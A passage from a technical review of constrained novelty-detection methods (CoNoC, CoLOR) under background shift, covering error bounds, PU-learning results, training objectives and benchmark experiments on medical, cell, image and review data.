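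In practice the hospital applies the rule to $n_S$ source records and $n_T$ target records. Call the detector it obtains $\hat h$, and let $h^*$ be the detector in the family with the lowest true error. The theorem requires that $d_\beta \le \varepsilon_{\text{shift}}$ and that the limit be high enough:

$$\beta \ge \beta(h^*) + \frac{C_S}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n_S}}.$$

Then, with probability at least $1-4\delta$,

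$$R(\hat h) \le R(h^*) + 4\varepsilon_{\text{shift}} + 2\bigl(\beta-\beta(h^*)\bigr) + C_S + C_T + \sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_S}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_T}}\right).$$

$C_S$ and $C_T$ are the Rademacher complexities of the family on the two samples. They measure how closely the family's best detector can match labels assigned by coin tosses. A family that can match such labels well can also produce detectors whose rates on the sample are far from their true rates.

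Wald and Saria prove the theorem by comparing $\hat h$ with $h^*$. The condition on $\beta$ ensures that $h^*$ almost certainly passes the limit on the source sample. The rule could therefore have chosen $h^*$, so $\hat h$ must flag at least as much of the target sample. Applying the exact formula for the error to both detectors gives

$$R(\hat h) - R(h^*) = a(h^*) - a(\hat h) + 2(1-\alpha)\bigl[P_K(\hat h) - P_K(h^*)\bigr].$$

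The first difference can be positive only through sampling error in the target. In the second, the proof replaces the rates on known target cases with the rates on source data and adds an allowance for the shift. The terms of the theorem come from these steps:

- $R(h^*)$ is the error that remains even with the best detector available. It is zero if the novel group is separable.
- $4\varepsilon_{\text{shift}}$ pays for replacing known target cases with source cases, once for each detector. Because the divergence already includes a factor of 2, $2\varepsilon_{\text{shift}}$ would be enough.
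- $2(\beta-\beta(h^*))$ is the cost of a limit higher than the best detector needs. The rule will use the unneeded allowance, and each false alarm counts twice, as in the exact formula.
- The other terms are sampling error. For a family with a finite VC dimension, they shrink roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n_S}$ and $1/\sqrt{n_T}$.

More monitoring data reduces only the sampling error. Wald and Saria suggest estimating $\varepsilon_{\text{shift}}$ using a second hospital where no new disease has appeared. Engineers would train a classifier to tell that hospital's records from the source's under the same false-alarm limit, then use its performance to estimate the divergence. This works only if the second hospital differs from the source at least as much as the known part of the target does.

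The proof also has a small gap. The limit applies to the detector's false-alarm rate on the source sample, but its true rate may be slightly higher than $\beta$. Strictly speaking, the bound on the divergence must therefore hold at a slightly higher rate too.

The theorem is cautious. In the running example, the two middle terms alone come to 22%, while the true error is 3.3%. When the group is separable and data are unlimited, a direct argument does better. The perfect detector passes any limit and flags a fraction $\alpha$ of the target, so the chosen detector flags at least that much, and the derived bound becomes

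$$R(\hat h) \le (1-\alpha)(2\beta + d_\beta).$$

In the running example, the bound on total error is 6.65% at a false-alarm limit of 1%, still above the 5% error from flagging nothing. The bound falls below 5% only if the limit is below about 0.75%. A bound on total error is also a weak guarantee of detection when the novel group is small. If the group makes up 5% of the target, a detector with a total error of 2% could still miss 40% of it.

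The theorem requires a limit above zero even for a perfect detector, which has $\beta(h^*) = 0$. This is because the proof that $h^*$ passes the limit uses an inequality that covers every detector in the family at once, and that inequality leaves a margin for sampling error. A perfect detector doesn't need the margin, since it never flags a source record.

The hospital can't know that its best detector is perfect, though. If the detector flags one source record in 10,000, there is a 63% chance that it flags at least one in a sample of 10,000. If it does, a limit of zero would exclude it, and the selection rule would have to choose a worse detector. Wald and Saria therefore recommend a limit above zero even for separable groups, higher for complex families and lower for large source samples. The theorem doesn't extend to unrestricted detectors. If every record is different, such a family can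 match any sequence of coin tosses, one per record, so its complexity stays at 1/2 however large the sample, and the limit would have to exceed 25%.

### When the limit is zero

Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, analyse a PU rule that allows no false alarms in the sample. Among the classifiers that label every positive example as positive, it chooses the one that labels the fewest unlabelled records as positive. In novelty detection, the positive examples are the source records and the unlabelled records are the target records, so the rule flags no source records and as many target records as it can. This is the same as Wald and Saria's rule with a limit of zero.

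Their main guarantees assume that some detector in the family makes no mistakes on the target. They don't require the hospital to know $\alpha$. They do require a measure of how well the source covers the known target cases:

$$r = \inf_A \frac{P_S(A)}{P_K(A)},$$

where $A$ ranges over the sets of inputs on which two detectors in the family disagree and which have positive probability among known target cases. Without background shift, $r$ is 1. In the running example, where B became 3.5 times as common, $r$ is about 0.29.

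The first result covers sources that contain only kinds of case still found among known target cases. If the family has VC dimension $V$, then the rule has an error of at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, once the samples reach sizes of order

$$n_S \sim \frac{V\ln\frac{1}{r\varepsilon}+\ln\frac1\delta}{r\varepsilon}, \qquad n_T \sim \frac{V\ln\frac1\varepsilon+\ln\frac1\delta}{\varepsilon}.$$

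Suppose a detector wrongly flags more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of known target cases. The perfect detector flags none of them, so the two disagree on a set whose source probability is at least $r\varepsilon$. With enough source records, at least one will fall in that set, and the rule will reject the faulty detector. The chosen detector therefore has few false alarms. It also flags at least as many target records as the perfect detector, so it misses at most as many novel records as the number of known records it wrongly flags. Sampling error adds a constant factor.

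The rule therefore needs more source data when a known group grows. In the running example, the shift multiplies the required number of source records by about 3.5, apart from a logarithmic factor. Halving the error $\varepsilon$ takes roughly twice as much data, whereas halving the sampling terms in the bound from Wald and Saria's theorem takes four times as much. This improvement comes from assuming a perfect detector.

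Mansouri and Ben-David also prove that the dependence on $r$ is unavoidable. For any family with a VC dimension of at least 2, no method can succeed on all such problems with fewer than about $(V+\ln(1/\delta))/(r\varepsilon)$ source records, even with unlimited target data. A known group that is rare enough in the source can make $r$ arbitrarily small without breaking support overlap. No source sample size fixed in advance is therefore enough for all separable problems with support overlap, although the rule eventually succeeds for any particular pair of populations. Wald and Saria infer the opposite from their theorem by dropping the terms in $\varepsilon_{\text{shift}}$ and $\beta$ for these problems. But support overlap makes the divergence zero only at $\beta = 0$, and the theorem requires $\beta > 0$.

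The hospital also needs some target data, even without background shift. Suppose that for every $n$ there is a set of $n$ inputs in which any single input can be flagged by a detector that flags none of the others. Then the hospital needs at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ target records, no matter how many source records it has.

### Known groups that disappear

The second result covers what Mansouri and Ben-David call positive covariate shift. The source may also contain groups that have vanished from the target, as long as those groups don't lie where the target has novel cases.

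A false-alarm limit of zero can fail when groups in the source are missing from the target. Suppose a hospital has stopped all planned surgery, and every available detector that catches the new disease also flags planned-surgery patients. Such a detector makes no mistakes on the target, which has none of these patients, but the rule rejects it because it flags many source records. Wald and Saria's version of separability excludes this case by requiring a detector that makes no mistakes on the source either. If such a detector exists, the argument for the first result holds even when groups have vanished.

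Without one, the hospital has to remove the irrelevant source records before applying the rule. Mansouri and Ben-David adapt an algorithm from earlier work on domain adaptation. It assumes that each of the $k$ measurements runs from 0 to 1:

1. Divide the space of inputs into boxes with sides of length $\gamma/\sqrt{k}$, so that no two points in a box are more than $\gamma$ apart.
2. Delete every source record whose box contains no target record.
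3. Among the detectors that flag none of the remaining source records, choose the one that flags the most target records.

The number $\gamma$ is a margin, meaning that wherever the target has data, the true answer and the perfect detector's answer must each stay the same throughout any ball of radius $\gamma$. Each box that contains target data is then entirely known or entirely novel, so the perfect detector flags none of the source records that survive the second step. The overlap condition also becomes stricter, because the boxes cut each set of disagreement into pieces and $r$ must now hold for those pieces. The hospital also needs a lower bound $\pi$ on the known share of the target, but not the exact share.

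Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the required sample sizes are

$$n_S \sim \frac{V}{r^2\varepsilon}, \qquad n_T \sim \frac{(\sqrt{k}/\gamma)^k}{\pi\varepsilon} + \frac{V}{\varepsilon}.$$

The size of the source sample now depends on $1/r^2$, because some of its records may fall in boxes too thinly populated to be useful. The target sample must reach every box that holds a meaningful share of the known cases, so its size grows with the number of boxes. With a margin of 0.1, two measurements give 200 boxes and ten give $10^{15}$. Mansouri and Ben-David consider the algorithm practical because unlabelled data are often plentiful, but a hospital with dozens of measurements per patient will never have that many records.

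Some of this data requirement is unavoidable, as an example shows. A fine grid of possible inputs is divided at random into three equal parts. The source covers parts 1 and 2. The target covers part 1 and either part 2, in which case nothing is novel, or part 3, which is entirely novel. The only available detectors flag nothing or flag parts 2 and 3 together. To choose between them, the hospital has to find out whether the source and target records outside part 1 come from the same part. Because the division is random, an input's location doesn't help, and the only evidence is whether the same inputs appear in both samples. In a grid of $N$ points, such repeats are rare until the samples contain about $\sqrt{N}$ records.

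A margin limits how fine the grid can be, but the number of grid points still grows exponentially with the number of measurements. At a margin of 0.1, with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both 5%, the lower bound on the total number of source and target records is about 5,300 for ten measurements and 41 million for twenty. The bound holds even with good overlap, since $r$ is never below 1/2 in this construction.

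### A limit compared with a price

Mansouri and Ben-David prove a further limit for settings where no perfect detector exists and $\alpha$ is unknown, and it applies even if the known population stays fixed. Suppose all records look the same, and either 5% or 95% of the target is novel. The best detector flags nothing in the first case and everything in the second, with an error of 5% either way. The data are identical in both cases, so any method must sometimes make the wrong choice, with an error of 95%, or 19 times the best possible. Wald and Saria's theorem has no such multiplier because it assumes the hospital knows roughly what $\beta(h^*)$ is. Here that rate is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so knowing it would reveal which case holds.

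Mansouri and Ben-David also study a version of the rule that puts a price on false alarms instead of a limit. It minimizes

$$1 - a(h) + \lambda\,\beta(h),$$

where $\lambda$ is the price. If the known population is fixed and $\alpha$ is known, the right price is $2(1-\alpha)$. The exact formula for the error shows why: with $P_K(h) = \beta(h)$, it becomes $\alpha - a(h) + 2(1-\alpha)\beta(h)$, which differs from the priced objective only by a constant.

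Background shift makes that penalty on false alarms too low. In the running example the penalty would be 1.9, but each percentage point of source false alarms in B adds 3.3 points of target flags, so the rule flags all of B and only 7% of its flags are correct. Mansouri and Ben-David's guarantee for arbitrary shifts doesn't exclude this outcome, because it uses the divergence over all events, including common ones, and the resulting bound on the error in this example is above 100%. A penalty above 3.3 would keep the rule from flagging B, but choosing it would require knowing how much B had grown. A false-alarm limit of 1% stops the rule after it has flagged 5% of B, regardless of how many target flags the rest of B would add.

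## Training the constrained detector and testing it on patients and cells

The constrained rule defines which detector is best but not how to train it, so Wald and Saria developed CoNoC (Constrained Novel Category detection). They got poor results from the more direct approach of training a model to maximize target flags, with a penalty for exceeding the false-alarm limit $\beta$.

They attribute the failure to overfitting. Rewarding every flag on a target record amounts to labelling every target record as novel, and in the running example 9,500 of those 10,000 labels would be wrong. A model can fit many of the wrong labels by memorizing the known records that happened to land in the target sample, which is useless on new data. The source labels are all correct, because no source record is novel.

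CoNoC therefore exchanges the objective and the constraint. It chooses a minimum target flag rate $m$ and looks for the detector with the fewest source false alarms that reaches it:

$$\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}}\; \beta(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad a(h) \ge m.$$

The model now learns mainly from the correct labels, and it gains nothing by flagging more of the target than $m$.

With the right $m$, solving the new problem also solves the original one. If the best detector under the original rule flags 8% of the target and $m$ is set to 8%, the new problem's solution flags at least as much of the target. It also has no more source false alarms than the original detector, which was within the limit. Since the right $m$ isn't known beforehand, CoNoC trains a model for each of several values. It then applies the original rule, keeping the model with the highest target flag rate among those whose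 source false-alarm rate is below $\beta$.

If the models could flag any set of records, training would give these results in the running example:

| Minimum target flag rate $m$ | Novel records flagged | B records flagged | Source false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 0 | 0% |
| 8% | 500 | 300 | 0.9% |
| 10% | 500 | 500 | 1.5% |
| 20% | 500 | 1,500 | 4.5% |

With a limit of 1%, CoNoC keeps the 8% model, which has 300 false alarms. The 5% model makes no mistakes, but CoNoC rejects it because it has fewer flags. If the list of values had skipped from 5% to 10%, CoNoC would have kept the 5% model.

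### The Lagrangian and the alternating updates

Gradient-based training can't work with counts of flags, because a tiny change in a model's parameters usually changes no flag at all. The model therefore gives each record a score $s(x)$ and flags the record if the score is positive, and CoNoC trains on smooth functions of the score. It combines the objective and the constraint in one formula, called a Lagrangian:

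$$L(s,\lambda) = \frac{1}{n_S}\sum_{x \in \text{source}} \ln\!\left(1+e^{s(x)}\right) + \lambda\left[m - \frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{x \in \text{target}} \frac{1}{1+e^{-s(x)}}\right], \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The first sum replaces the count of false alarms with the log loss on the source records. The second replaces the count of target flags by applying the sigmoid function to each target record's score and adding up the results. A target record with a score of 3 counts as 0.95 of a flag, and one with a score of −3 counts as 0.05. No target record can count as more than one flag, but the loss on a source false alarm keeps rising with its score.

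The number $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, sets the price of falling short of the minimum flag rate. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Keep $\lambda$ fixed and adjust the model's parameters slightly to reduce $L$. CoNoC does this with Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent.
2. Keep the model fixed and change $\lambda$ in proportion to the bracket, without letting it fall below zero.

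If the smooth flag rate on the target is below $m$, the bracket is positive and $\lambda$ rises, so the next model update puts more weight on flagging. Once the rate exceeds $m$, $\lambda$ falls and the updates put more weight on reducing false alarms on the source.

The 2023 paper contains two slips that matter for implementation. As printed, its Lagrangian has the opposite sign in the bracket from the one shown here, which would penalize target flags instead of rewarding them. Chung and colleagues, who later used the method on networks of documents and products, give the same sign as here. The 2023 paper's step-by-step listing also refers to the direct version of the problem, although its text explains that this version works badly.

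The smooth flag rate can reach the minimum even if the model flags nothing. If every target record had a score of about −2.9, each would count as 0.05 of a flag and the smooth rate would be 5%. After every pass through the training data, CoNoC therefore counts actual flags on validation records set aside before training. It uses these counts to choose when to stop training each model and which model to keep. The error bound for the constrained rule assumes exact counts and an exact solution, so it applies to CoNoC only as far as its approximations are good.

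In validation results that Chaudhari and colleagues published for a later version of the method, performance depended heavily on this last choice. In five runs on photographs, the models trained with a minimum of 45% flagged only 0% to 7% of the target validation records. In one of these runs, the models trained with minimums of 5% and 15% had an AUPRC of 0.05, about chance, while those trained with 2%, 10% and 20% reached at least 0.85. The selection rule chose one of the good models without using labels for the novel group.

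### The design of the tests

Wald and Saria tested CoNoC on two public datasets. MIMIC-III contains hospital records of intensive-care stays. Each record in the tests had 714 statistics computed from the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, and the groups were diagnoses such as pneumonia and kidney disease. Tabula Muris contains measurements of gene activity in single mouse cells, with 2,866 numbers for each cell, and the groups were cell types. The detectors were not given the group labels.

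To create a background shift, Wald and Saria drew a random number between 0.1 and 1 for each known group, then put that fraction of the group's records in the source and the rest in the target. They put all the novel records in the target. They drew new numbers for each of the 15 repetitions on MIMIC-III and the 8 on Tabula Muris.

Wald and Saria point out that many benchmarks use shifts designed to make standard methods fail, and that theirs does not. But random splitting leaves out some of the hardest shifts. Each known group keeps at least about a tenth of its records in the source, so its share of the known cases can grow roughly elevenfold at most. The test therefore can't include an outbreak that takes a known disease from 0.1% of cases to 10%.

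The intensive-care test also used only one diagnosis as the novel group. Wald and Saria kept it the same in all 15 repetitions and changed only the shift among the other diagnoses. Many patients have several diagnoses, and anyone with the chosen one counted as novel, even if they also had a familiar disease. In the cell data, the size of the novel group varied widely from run to run.

Wald and Saria compared CoNoC with a domain classifier and with propensity weighting, which uses the domain classifier's calibrated scores as weights. All three methods used a linear model on the patients and a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units on the cells. CoNoC's limit $\beta$ was 0.01 throughout.

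### Large relative gains, modest scores

Some random shifts made detection harder for every method. Wald and Saria therefore divided each method's score by the best score in the same run, so the winner of a run gets 1. The table shows the averages of these relative scores, together with the averages of the raw scores that they list for each run:

| Method | Patients: relative AUPRC | Patients: raw AUPRC | Cells: relative AUPRC | Cells: raw AUPRC |
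|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain classifier | 0.797 | 0.32 | 0.815 | 0.58 |
| Propensity weighting | 0.854 | 0.35 | 0.428 | 0.33 |
| CoNoC | 0.995 | 0.40 | 0.999 | 0.68 |

CoNoC had the highest AUPRC in 13 of the 15 runs on patients and 7 of the 8 on cells. In the other three runs, it was at most 0.02 below the highest. On cells, propensity weighting did worse than the domain classifier in every run.

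A relative score of 0.995 means that CoNoC was nearly always the best of the three, not that it was nearly perfect. Its raw AUPRC on the patients ranged from 0.295 to 0.476. A ranking with an AUPRC of 0.40 could help a doctor choose which records to read first, but many of those records would still be false alarms. The data are partly responsible, since the oracle classifier also made mistakes on these records.

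How far these scores are above chance depends on the novel share, for which Wald and Saria give conflicting figures. The paper puts it between 0.005 and 0.06. The supplement gives about 0.075 for MIMIC-III and 0.011 to 0.237 for Tabula Muris, where three of the eight runs are above 0.06. The supplement's figures are probably the ones to use, because it lists the share for each cell-data run beside the scores. By those figures, CoNoC's average AUPRC on patients was a little over five times the chance level.

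The differences in AUROC were smaller. CoNoC averaged 0.84 on patients, compared with 0.79 for the domain classifier and 0.81 for propensity weighting. On cells it averaged 0.90, while the other two averaged 0.87. In one run on cells, CoNoC had the lowest AUROC of the three, at 0.755, but the highest AUPRC, at 0.41 compared with 0.32 and 0.15. This result is consistent with a method that concentrates on the top of the list and may order the rest less well.

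Wald and Saria did not report the precision or recall of CoNoC's yes-or-no decisions, which a hospital using the method would need to know.

### Errors in estimating the novel share

The closest thing to a test of those decisions is a comparison of estimates of $\alpha$. CoNoC's estimate is simply the fraction of target validation records that it flags. For the other two methods, Wald and Saria tried two estimators: Elkan and Noto's, and one based on a 2003 paper by Li and Liu that limits the source false-alarm rate to 10%. They measured the relative error

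$$\left|\,1-\frac{\hat\alpha}{\alpha}\,\right|,$$

which is 0.75 if the true share is 4% and the estimate is 1%. The averages were:

| Method and estimator | Patients | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| Domain classifier, Elkan and Noto | 0.28 | 6.60 |
| Domain classifier, false-alarm limit | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Propensity weighting, Elkan and Noto | 0.62 | 6.58 |
| Propensity weighting, false-alarm limit | 0.54 | 0.50 |
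| CoNoC, fraction flagged | 0.44 | 0.76 |

An error of 6.6 means the estimate was 7.6 times the true share, so a group that made up 5% of the target would appear to make up 38%. The same estimator failed similarly in the running example, where it estimated 43%, an error of 7.6.

Yet Elkan and Noto's estimator, combined with the domain classifier, gave the most accurate estimates of $\alpha$ on the patients. Wald and Saria regard this as luck, since its assumption of a fixed known population was false there too. Two errors may have partly cancelled, because background shift pushes the estimate up and novel cases that look like source records push it down. A good estimate of $\alpha$ also doesn't imply good detection, since the domain classifier was on average the worst of the three methods at ranking these patients.

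CoNoC avoided the enormous errors, but its estimates were still poor. An error of 0.44 on a share of 7.5% is about 3.3 percentage points. On the cells, the standard deviation of its error was 0.99, larger than the average error, so some estimates must have been more than double the true share. False alarms raise the fraction flagged and missed novel cases lower it, so these errors can cancel. In the running example, a detector that flagged 250 novel records and 250 from B would correctly estimate the share at 5% while missing half of the novel group.

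### No advantage without background shift

CoNoC's advantage depends on a shift in the known population. Without a shift, CoNoC and the domain classifier ranked the records equally well in Wald and Saria's artificial example with two known clusters. The paper reports the same result for an experiment on MIMIC-III without a shift, but the supplement shows only the artificial example.

Chung and colleagues provide better evidence from real data. They combined CoNoC's constrained training with a step that learns from the links in a network, such as citations between papers, and compared the result with three other methods on four datasets. They controlled the strength of the shift by changing how much of each known category went into the source. With the full shift, their method had the highest AUROC on all four datasets. With no shift, its average rank was 2.5 out of 4, slightly better than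 the domain classifier's 2.75.

They also tested the constrained training without the extra step, on these four datasets and one with a natural split by date. Under shift, its AUROC was 0.05 to 0.12 higher than the domain classifier's on four of the five datasets and 0.003 lower on the fifth. So the gain seen on patients and cells extends to other kinds of data, and most of it comes from the constraint.

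The 2023 tests on patients and cells used a linear model with about 700 parameters and a network with fewer than 200,000. Training models this small takes little compute, so a separate one can be trained for every minimum flag rate. A large network takes far more compute to train each time, and it may have enough parameters to memorize every record in both samples.

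## Constrained detection with large networks and several known classes

Wald and Saria's guarantee for the constrained rule is vacuous for a network that can memorize its training data. Both Rademacher complexities stay at 1/2, as they do for unrestricted detectors, so the error bound exceeds 150%.

In the running example, such a network could flag any 500 of the target records it trained on and none of the source records. Any such choice would meet a minimum flag rate of 5% with no false alarms, so the network's performance on the training data is not evidence that it has found the novel group. Engineers use large networks anyway, because networks that fit their training data perfectly often do well on new data too, which researchers call benign overfitting.

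Chaudhari and colleagues adapted the constrained rule to large networks and to sources with several labelled classes. Their method, CoLOR (Constrained Learning for Open-set Recognition), finds the novel group and sorts the remaining target records into the known classes.

### One network with many heads

CoNoC, the earlier method, trains a separate model for each candidate value of the minimum flag rate $m$. CoLOR trains one network that turns each record into a list of features, which feed several small output layers called heads. One head sorts records into the known classes. Each of the others is a novelty detector with its own minimum flag rate. The main tests used ten of these detectors, with rates from 2% to 45%.

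Let $s_m(x)$ be the score from the novelty head with minimum rate $m$, and $\ell_{\text{class}}(x,y)$ the usual log loss for assigning record $x$ to its known class $y$. All the heads train together on

$$\frac{1}{n_S}\sum_{(x,y) \in \text{source}}\Bigl[\ell_{\text{class}}(x,y)+\sum_m \ln\bigl(1+e^{s_m(x)}\bigr)\Bigr]+\sum_m \lambda_m\Bigl[m-\frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{x \in \text{target}}\frac{1}{1+e^{-s_m(x)}}\Bigr].$$

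The novelty terms are the same as in CoNoC, with one copy and one multiplier $\lambda_m$ for each head.

The paper by Chaudhari and colleagues contains two sign errors that matter to anyone implementing the method from it. The inequality in the training problem is reversed, which makes $m$ a maximum flag rate instead of a minimum. A head could then satisfy the constraint, with no false alarms, by flagging nothing. The printed loss has the matching error.

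After training, CoLOR chooses among the ten novelty heads by CoNoC's rule, counting flags on held-out records with a false-alarm limit of 1%. These counts are meaningful even if the network memorizes its training data, because it never trained on the held-out records and the method compares only ten heads. The counts can still be imprecise. With 2,000 held-out records from each dataset, a standard inequality guarantees only that, with 95% probability, all twenty rates (one for each head on each dataset) are within about 4 percentage points of their true values.

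Sharing the features saves a lot of computation. Chaudhari and colleagues also expected it to improve detection, because features that serve several tasks tend to be simpler. They don't have a theory of why this would help under background shift, but their experiments partly support it. On photographs of scenes, adding the classification head raised the average AUPRC for novelty from 0.80 to 0.91. With a stronger pretrained network, adding the head lowered the AUPRC from 0.97 to 0.95. On product reviews, the gains ranged from 0.01 to 0.07.

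The number of candidate rates had little effect in the scene tests, but their range mattered. For one novel group, which made up about 6% of the target, AUPRC fell from 0.93 to 0.59 when the lowest candidate was 20%. The results for three other ranges match, digit for digit, those from the comparison of different numbers of candidates, so at least one set is a misprint.

### A theorem about detectors that memorize

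Chaudhari and colleagues also set out to prove that constrained training can beat a domain classifier when both can memorize everything. They study a single known class and a linear detector, which scores a record $x$ by $w^\top x$. The list of weights $w$ has $d$ entries, more than the number of records in both samples together. Two directions at right angles, $\mu$ and $\eta$, determine where the records lie:

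- Source cases centre on $\mu$.
- Known target cases centre on $-\mu$, so the background shift has moved the whole known population.
- Novel cases centre on $-\eta$.

The length $r_\mu$ of $\mu$ is the size of the shift, and the length $r_\eta$ of $\eta$ is the strength of the novel group's signal. Each record also contains noise with a length of about 1, spread over the $d$ measurements. With so many measurements, the noise in one record is almost perpendicular to the noise in any other. A detector can therefore memorize a record by adding that record's noise to $w$, which hardly changes the other records' scores.

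Many choices of $w$ fit the training data perfectly, and gradient-based training tends towards the shortest. The theorem therefore compares the shortest $w$ that meets each method's conditions. A domain classifier must give every source record a score of at most −1 and every target record a score of at least 1. The constrained detector must also give every target record a score of at least 1, but it only has to give source records a score of 0 or less.

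Let $n_K$ and $n_N$ be the numbers of known and novel records in a target sample of size $n_T$. According to the version of the theorem with a full proof, the domain classifier has an AUROC below 0.5 and the constrained detector has one above 0.9, with high probability, if the source sample is at least as large as the target sample, $d$ is large enough, and

$$\min(r_\eta,r_\mu)\ge\frac{16}{\sqrt{n_T}},\qquad r_\mu\le\tfrac12\sqrt{n_K},\qquad \frac{r_\eta}{r_\mu}\le\frac{1}{8\left(1+\sqrt{n_T n_N}\right)}.$$

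The argument about the domain classifier compares how much learning and memorizing add to the squared length of $w$. Using the direction of the shift separates the source from the known target cases and adds only about $1/r_\mu^2$. The novel records also need a score of 1. Learning their direction adds about $1/r_\eta^2$, while memorizing them adds about $n_N$, so memorizing adds less if the group is small and its signal weak. On new data, known target cases then score about 1 and novel cases about 0, so the novel cases wrongly rank lower. The proof finds a minimum length of $w$ for detectors that rank novel cases higher, then constructs a detector with a shorter $w$ that ranks them lower. For the constrained detector, the proof is meant to do the reverse, with a minimum length for bad detectors and a shorter $w$ for a good one.

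Chaudhari and colleagues present the result as covering rare novel groups, and the theorem's stated limit on $\alpha$ is about 1 in 500 for samples of equal size. The other conditions are much stricter. Chaining them together gives

$$\frac{16}{\sqrt{n_T}}\le r_\eta\le\frac{r_\mu}{8\sqrt{n_T n_N}}\le\frac{\sqrt{n_K}}{16\sqrt{n_T n_N}}\le\frac{1}{16\sqrt{n_N}}.$$

Comparing the two ends shows that $\sqrt{n_N/n_T}$ is at most 1/256, so $\alpha \le 1/65{,}536$. The 5% share in the running example is more than 3,000 times too large, and so are typical shares in the paper's experiments. The conditions also require $r_\mu > 128$, which puts the known target cases more than 90,000 standard deviations from the source. At that distance, the supports overlap only because a normal density is positive everywhere.

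Other versions of the theorem don't solve this problem. The one in the main text covers no cases, because its conditions require $r_\eta/r_\mu$ to be at most $32/N$ and also at least about $90/N$, where $N$ is the total number of records. The appendix gives two more versions without proofs. One allows novel shares of up to 9/16,384 (about 1 in 1,820), and the other allows up to 1/1,024.

The half of the proof about the constrained detector also contains an error. Suppose 100,000 target records include one novel record, with $r_\eta = 0.06$ and $r_\mu = 155$, which satisfies the three displayed conditions. Learning the novel direction would add about 278 to the squared length of $w$, while memorizing the one record would add about 1. The constrained detector's conditions are looser than the domain classifier's, so it can also memorize the record, and the shortest solution does so. It then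 ranks new novel cases below known ones, as the domain classifier does. The error is in the proof's minimum length for bad detectors, which treats known and novel target records as if they pulled $w$ in opposite directions, although training requires high scores for both. Memorizing also adds less to the squared length than learning the novel direction does under the conditions of the two unproved versions.

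A constraint does help in this model, but under different conditions. When $d$ is very large, one can solve for both detectors directly. The average scores on new target data are

$$\text{novel: } \frac{n_N r_\eta^2}{1+n_N r_\eta^2},\qquad \text{known: } \frac{M r_\mu^2}{1+M r_\mu^2},$$

where $M$ is $n_K$ for the constrained detector and $n_K+n_S$ for the domain classifier. The domain classifier has to push every source record down to −1, which gives it an extra reason to rely on the shift. The constrained detector has no such reason, because a source score of 0 is low enough. With equal samples and a novel share of 5%, the constrained detector ranks novel cases higher once their signal is about 4.4 times as strong as the shift, and the domain classifier once it is about 6.2 times as strong. Between these values, only the constrained detector works.

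The paper's simulations roughly fit this calculation. The novel share was 15%, so the constrained detector should start to work when the signal is about 2.4 times as strong as the shift. CoLOR's AUROC was 0.09 when the signal and the shift were equally strong, 0.46 when the signal was twice as strong, and 0.70 when it was three times as strong. The domain classifier's results are harder to use because some combine an AUROC near 0 with an AUPRC near 1, which is impossible.

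### Scenes, small pictures and product reviews

The case for CoLOR therefore rests mainly on its experiments, which used three public datasets:

- SUN397 contains photographs of places. The known classes were kinds of indoor scene, and the shift changed the proportions of subtypes such as bakeries and banquet halls. The novel group was a kind of natural landscape.
- CIFAR100 contains tiny pictures of objects and living things. The known classes were aquatic mammals, fish, flowers and birds, and the shift changed the mix of species within each. The novel group was babies, men, butterflies, rockets or streetcars.
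- Amazon Reviews contains text about six categories of product, each of which served in turn as the novel group. The shift changed the balance of positive and negative reviews.

Chaudhari and colleagues repeated each test with five random shifts. They trained a full network from scratch on CIFAR100, and on the other datasets they trained only a few layers on top of a pretrained network. These are the average AUPRC scores:

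| Dataset | Novel share | Domain classifier | PULSE | CoLOR | Runs in which CoLOR was best of eight methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.91 | 14 of 15 |
| CIFAR100 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 15 of 25 |
| Amazon Reviews | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 21 of 30 |

The paper gives the novel shares inconsistently. Its overview of the experiments lists 0.16 for CIFAR100 and 0.07 for Amazon Reviews, but its main results reverse the two figures. The class-by-class results agree with the main results, and the table uses those shares. The discrepancy affects how the scores compare with chance. With the table's shares, CoLOR's AUPRC was nearly five times the chance level on CIFAR100 and a little over three times on Amazon Reviews, although the raw score was higher on Amazon Reviews.

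On SUN397, CoLOR's ranking had few false alarms near the top. No other method came close, although ANNA, a competitor designed for images and not among the eight, reached 0.73. Ranking by the classifier's confidence was close to random. CoLOR's gains were smaller on the other datasets. On Amazon Reviews, it scored 0.54, compared with 0.51 for uPU, a PU method that assumes a fixed known population. On CIFAR100, its average AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.76 for ARPL, a standard open-set classifier.

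Without background shift, CoLOR lost its advantage on SUN397, with an AUPRC of 0.99 compared with 1.00 for the domain classifier. The paper's summary mixes runs from two pretrained networks, but these figures are the same for both. On CIFAR100 without a shift, both methods scored 0.29. Wald and Saria found the same pattern with small models, and it is good evidence that the constraint helps specifically with changes in the known population.

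PULSE's low scores are weaker evidence about the effect of shift. These tests deliberately violate its label-shift assumption, but its AUPRC on SUN397 was only 0.20 even without the violation. The novel groups were also much smaller than in the tests by Garg and colleagues in which PULSE did well.

Chaudhari and colleagues also measured how well the methods combined classifying known cases with detecting novel ones, using the open-set classification rate (OSCR). This summarizes how many known cases a model labels correctly at different rates of mistaking novel cases for known ones. On SUN397, CoLOR had the highest OSCR of the eight methods, at 0.81 against 0.68 for the next best. On CIFAR100, PULSE was ahead, at 0.62 to CoLOR's 0.59, and on Amazon Reviews CoLOR tied with two others at 0.56. A hospital that mainly wants correct diagnoses for familiar diseases would therefore gain less from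 CoLOR than one that mainly wants to find the new disease.

Joint training did improve accuracy on the known indoor scenes. After the shift, a classifier trained on the source alone labelled 72% of them correctly, and CoLOR labelled 83%. CAC, a method that keeps the features of each known class close together, labelled 85% correctly but was poor at finding the new landscapes.

### What the pretrained network has already seen

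The pretrained network that supplies the features, often called the backbone, can matter as much as the detection method. Chaudhari and colleagues repeated the SUN397 tests with CLIP, a larger network that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. This changed the average AUPRC under background shift as follows:

| Method | ResNet50 backbone | CLIP backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Domain classifier | 0.54 | 0.87 |
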